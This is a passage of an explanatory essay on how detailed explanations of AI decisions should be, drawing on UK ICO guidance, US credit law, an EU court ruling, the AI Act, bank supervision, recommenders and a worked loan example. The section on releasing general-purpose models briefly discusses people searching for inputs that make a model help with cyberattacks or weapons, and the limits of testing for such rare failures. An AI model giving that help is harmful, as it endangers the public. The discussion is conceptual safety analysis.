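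Companies also have reasons to keep explanations short. According to the ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, companies told the regulator before the guidance appeared that explaining their systems was generally technically feasible. They worried more about cost, commercial secrecy and people gaming the system.

The guidance is still useful, but its legal parts are out of date. In December 2025, it was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. It was still online in July 2026. It offers good practice and has never been a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. The ICO's *Technology* page listed a final version of separate guidance on automated decisions as planned for winter 2026, but didn't mention a new edition of the Turing guidance.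 A statutory code on AI and automated decisions was still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Organisations can still use the five factors, but they should take their legal duties from the newer rules.

### A refused loan in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to request them. It isn't enough for the lender to say that the applicant did not reach its minimum score or to cite its internal standards.

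Under the official commentary on the rule, the lender's explanation must have high fidelity but needs little depth. The reasons must be factors the scoring system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it would puzzle the applicant. But giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

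The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified or among all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment history | 35 | 50 | 55 |
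| Card debt | 15 | 35 | 30 |

The applicant's largest gaps are in card debt (20 points) and payment history (15) when compared with people who barely qualified, but in income (25) and payment history (20) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore name card debt or leave it out, and both notices would be accurate. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

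A scorecard assigns points to each factor, but with a complex model the lender has to divide the score among the features, often using Shapley values. Different methods of doing this can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The duty is still in force. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, issued guidance that a model's complexity doesn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn many guidance documents, and in November 2025 it proposed to narrow other parts of Regulation B. Neither step removes the duty, which comes from the statute and the rule, but how strictly the bureau will enforce it is less certain.

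### A refused loan in the European Union

The main European ruling, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), began with a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, contrary to the assessment, suggested her credit was very good.

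A statement that factors have equal weight is too vague to contest. If three factors count equally, a person who scores 90, 90 and 15 has the same average as a person who scores 65 on all three, but only the first has an obvious score to question. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough.

An expert appointed by another Austrian court called for much more detail. He wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule.

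The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the decision. The court added that complexity doesn't release a company from the duty to explain. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result, but left the Austrian court to decide.

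The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement, though the court did not say how to measure it. A statement about what would have changed the result suits this requirement, because anyone with access to the model can test the statement by running the model again. Such a statement can still leave out a main reason for the refusal, such as the customer's address.

The customer also can't test the statement herself. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling allows two depths of explanation, a short one for the customer and a full one for an authority that can check it.

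### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also separates the explanation for a system's user from the one for the person it affects. Article 13 protects the organisations that use high-risk systems, and most of what it requires is general explanation. It contains the rules on interpretable output and instructions described earlier for medical devices. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups.

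Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. It applies if an organisation relied on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation doesn't have to explain how the model computes its output.

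The EU AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Court of Justice has found such a right in data protection law for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the decision with a model's help.

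Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. Its chapter had a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the article depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which is in the postponed chapter. People may therefore find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

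### Bank supervision

A bank supervisor needs a broader explanation than a borrower does, because a model that makes the same error on thousands of loans can endanger the whole bank. She has expert knowledge, weeks to study the model and access to the bank's documents. She can't rely on quick independent checks, since it may be decades before a model for predicting losses in a financial crisis can be properly tested.

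*Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, found that existing rules on managing model risk rarely mention explainability, but implicitly require it by requiring banks to document, validate and review their models. Banks may not be able to meet these requirements with complex AI models. Explanation methods don't fully solve this problem, because they can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper proposes letting banks use models that are harder to explain if the models perform better and the banks control the risks. In terms of Rao's trilemma, this means accepting less explanation in exchange for more capability.

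The proposal is stricter for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a floor for the results. Under the international Basel III standards, the floor is 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. In simplified terms, if the standard method gives a capital requirement of €100 million and the bank's own model gives €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million.

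A capital floor limits the damage from an unnoticed error, so a less complete explanation is acceptable, much as it is in medicine when there is an independent test. The supervisor still needs to know where the model is likely to fail, because a bank could be short of capital even at the floor.

### A film recommendation

A viewer can check a film recommendation by watching the trailer, and a bad one usually wastes an evening at worst. The reasoning about q, L and c therefore implies that an explanation is worth reading for at most a few words, such as "because you watched two heist films". Viewers may like such an explanation, and it helps them correct the system if someone else used their account. It does no serious harm if it is only roughly true.

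The ICO would require slightly more. It accepts that people don't expect long explanations of a recommender's safety or performance, but thinks organisations should still explain the basic reasoning and who is responsible. An optional page for viewers seems enough. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms. This rule covers platforms that publish users' content, so a service that streams only licensed films may fall outside it.

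The case is different when a recommender affects people's opportunities. The ICO gives the example of a system that shows advertisements for leadership roles mainly to men. An explanation of a single recommendation wouldn't reveal this, because a woman who sees an advertisement for shoes can't know which job advertisement she didn't see. An auditor has to compare results across many users. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance also lists effects on behaviour and consumer choice among the signs that a decision may be significant, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. A decision that is trivial for an adult can be significant for a child.

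So the viewer hardly needs an explanation, but the company and its auditors may need a general one of the same system.

### Releasing a powerful general-purpose model

A developer that releases a powerful general-purpose model can't rely on an explanation's average fidelity, because the worst harm may come from very rare behaviour. If the model answers 100 million requests a day and the explanation "the model refuses to help with attacks" correctly describes 99.99% of its answers, there are still 10,000 exceptions a day. In a film recommender, that many exceptions would mean 10,000 people see a poor suggestion, but in a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons, a single exception could matter more than all the other answers together.

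Rare behaviour may also become common, because people who want the model to misbehave will search for inputs that make it do so, and can share what they find. The proportion of exceptions in a test on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to how common they will become.

Testing alone can't rule out rare failures. If a developer tests n random requests and finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in a million, which is 300 failures a day for a system that handles 100 million requests a day. This limit holds only if future requests resemble the tests.

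An explanation of the mechanism could help, as it did when researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to find a failure on unusual inputs. It would have to be deep but could cover only the parts of the model that produce the dangerous behaviour. Nobody has produced such an explanation for a model of this size. A long description of ordinary behaviour would not replace it, because the extra detail would cover only harmless cases.

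Developers have to limit the harm from model behaviour they can't explain. They can give access to a small group first, monitor use, and withdraw the model if it misbehaves. They can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, so publishing them calls for stronger evidence of safety than offering access through a website. Article 55 of the AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to explain how the models work internally.

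### Methods that adjust depth

One explanation can serve readers with different needs if it has layers. The ICO's *Task 6*, another part of the joint guidance, recommends showing people the most important information first and letting them open more detail, to avoid overloading them. They should also be able to discuss the decision with a competent person, since no written explanation will cover every question.

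What an organisation explains can also depend on timing. The guidance separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation built, tested and manages a system, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular result. An organisation can give people most of the general explanation before a decision and the particular reasons afterwards.

This division is harder to maintain for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions and may use different data each time. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the regulator questioned whether a general explanation before an agent starts its task is enough. The regulator suggested that notices and requests for approval along the way may be necessary, even if they slow people down.

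Layered explanations work only if the top layer is true by itself, because many people will read nothing else. The top layer can omit detail, but it shouldn't omit an exception that applies to the reader. For example, "patients with A are at high risk" is the wrong summary for a patient with A who is an exception because they also have the rare feature B.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, let a program choose the depth. They start with a formula that symbolic regression has fitted to data. One language model describes the formula in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. If they differ by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on any input, the first language model writes a more detailed description. There are five levels:

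1. the overall trend
2. each term and the direction of its effect
3. the relative size of the effects
4. curves and interactions
5. a full account of every term

The process produced a faithful description in 84% of 250 runs on five data sets. In 57% of all runs, it only named the terms and their directions. A description could be faithful to the formula even when the formula fit the data poorly. On one data set, 90% of the runs succeeded although the formulas explained at most 30% of the variance.

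Larger formulas needed only slightly more detail. The correlation between a formula's size and the level of detail it required was 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. This is weak evidence about complex models, because the formulas had only 3 to 17 parts. In four of the five data sets, the required level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas. Much of the variation therefore came from the language models.

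The levels are also a poor measure of length. If a description gives only terms and directions, a reader can't tell whether a coefficient is 2 or 3. Yet the other model could recover a formula almost exactly from many descriptions at that level, so the first model must often have included numbers that its instructions didn't require. Mayrhuber and colleagues also haven't tested whether people understand the descriptions.

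It is still a good idea to lengthen an explanation only after it fails a test, but the test has to suit the application. If a formula behaves differently on 1% of inputs, 200 random inputs have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it does so on 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. An 18% chance may be acceptable for a film recommender, but someone assessing a dangerous model would have to search for the exceptions deliberately.

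### A procedure for choosing depth

An organisation can combine these considerations in five steps:

1. Identify the reader and what the reader will do with the explanation.
2. Estimate the cost of a mistake, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is.
3. Look for an independent check, and use it if it is cheap.
4. Decide which cases the explanation must cover and how faithful it must be for each important group.
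5. Start with the shortest explanation that might do. Test it on the model and on readers, and lengthen it only where it fails.

If no explanation passes, the organisation should use a simpler model or restrict what the complex one decides.

A loan applicant refused by a bank wants to contest the decision or qualify next time. A mistake could cost her thousands of euros, and she has weeks to respond, so a page of explanation is reasonable. The prediction itself is hard to check, because the bank will never see whether she would have repaid. She can check her own data for errors, so the explanation should list the data that affected the decision.

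Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. One applicant's risk is 14%, and her card balances are at 80% of their limits. When the bank reruns the model with her balances at 40%, her risk falls to 9%. The shortest useful explanation is "We would have approved your loan if your card balances had been at 40% of their limits."

But she would probably use her savings to pay off the cards. With balances at 40% and only €500 in savings, the model gives a risk of 11%, so the bank would refuse her again even though the explanation passed the test on the model. The bank should therefore add that she needs to keep her savings. It should also name any other principal reason for the refusal, even one she can't change.

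The bank can run the same test on 1,000 past refusals, changing each applicant's data as advised in that applicant's explanation. If 970 become approvals, the bank should find out whether the other 30 have something in common, such as being self-employed, and give that group different reasons. The bank's model reviewers need these results for all groups, while the applicant needs only her page. If the bank can't find reasons that hold for a group, it can replace the model with an additive one, which would probably be almost as accurate on this kind of data.
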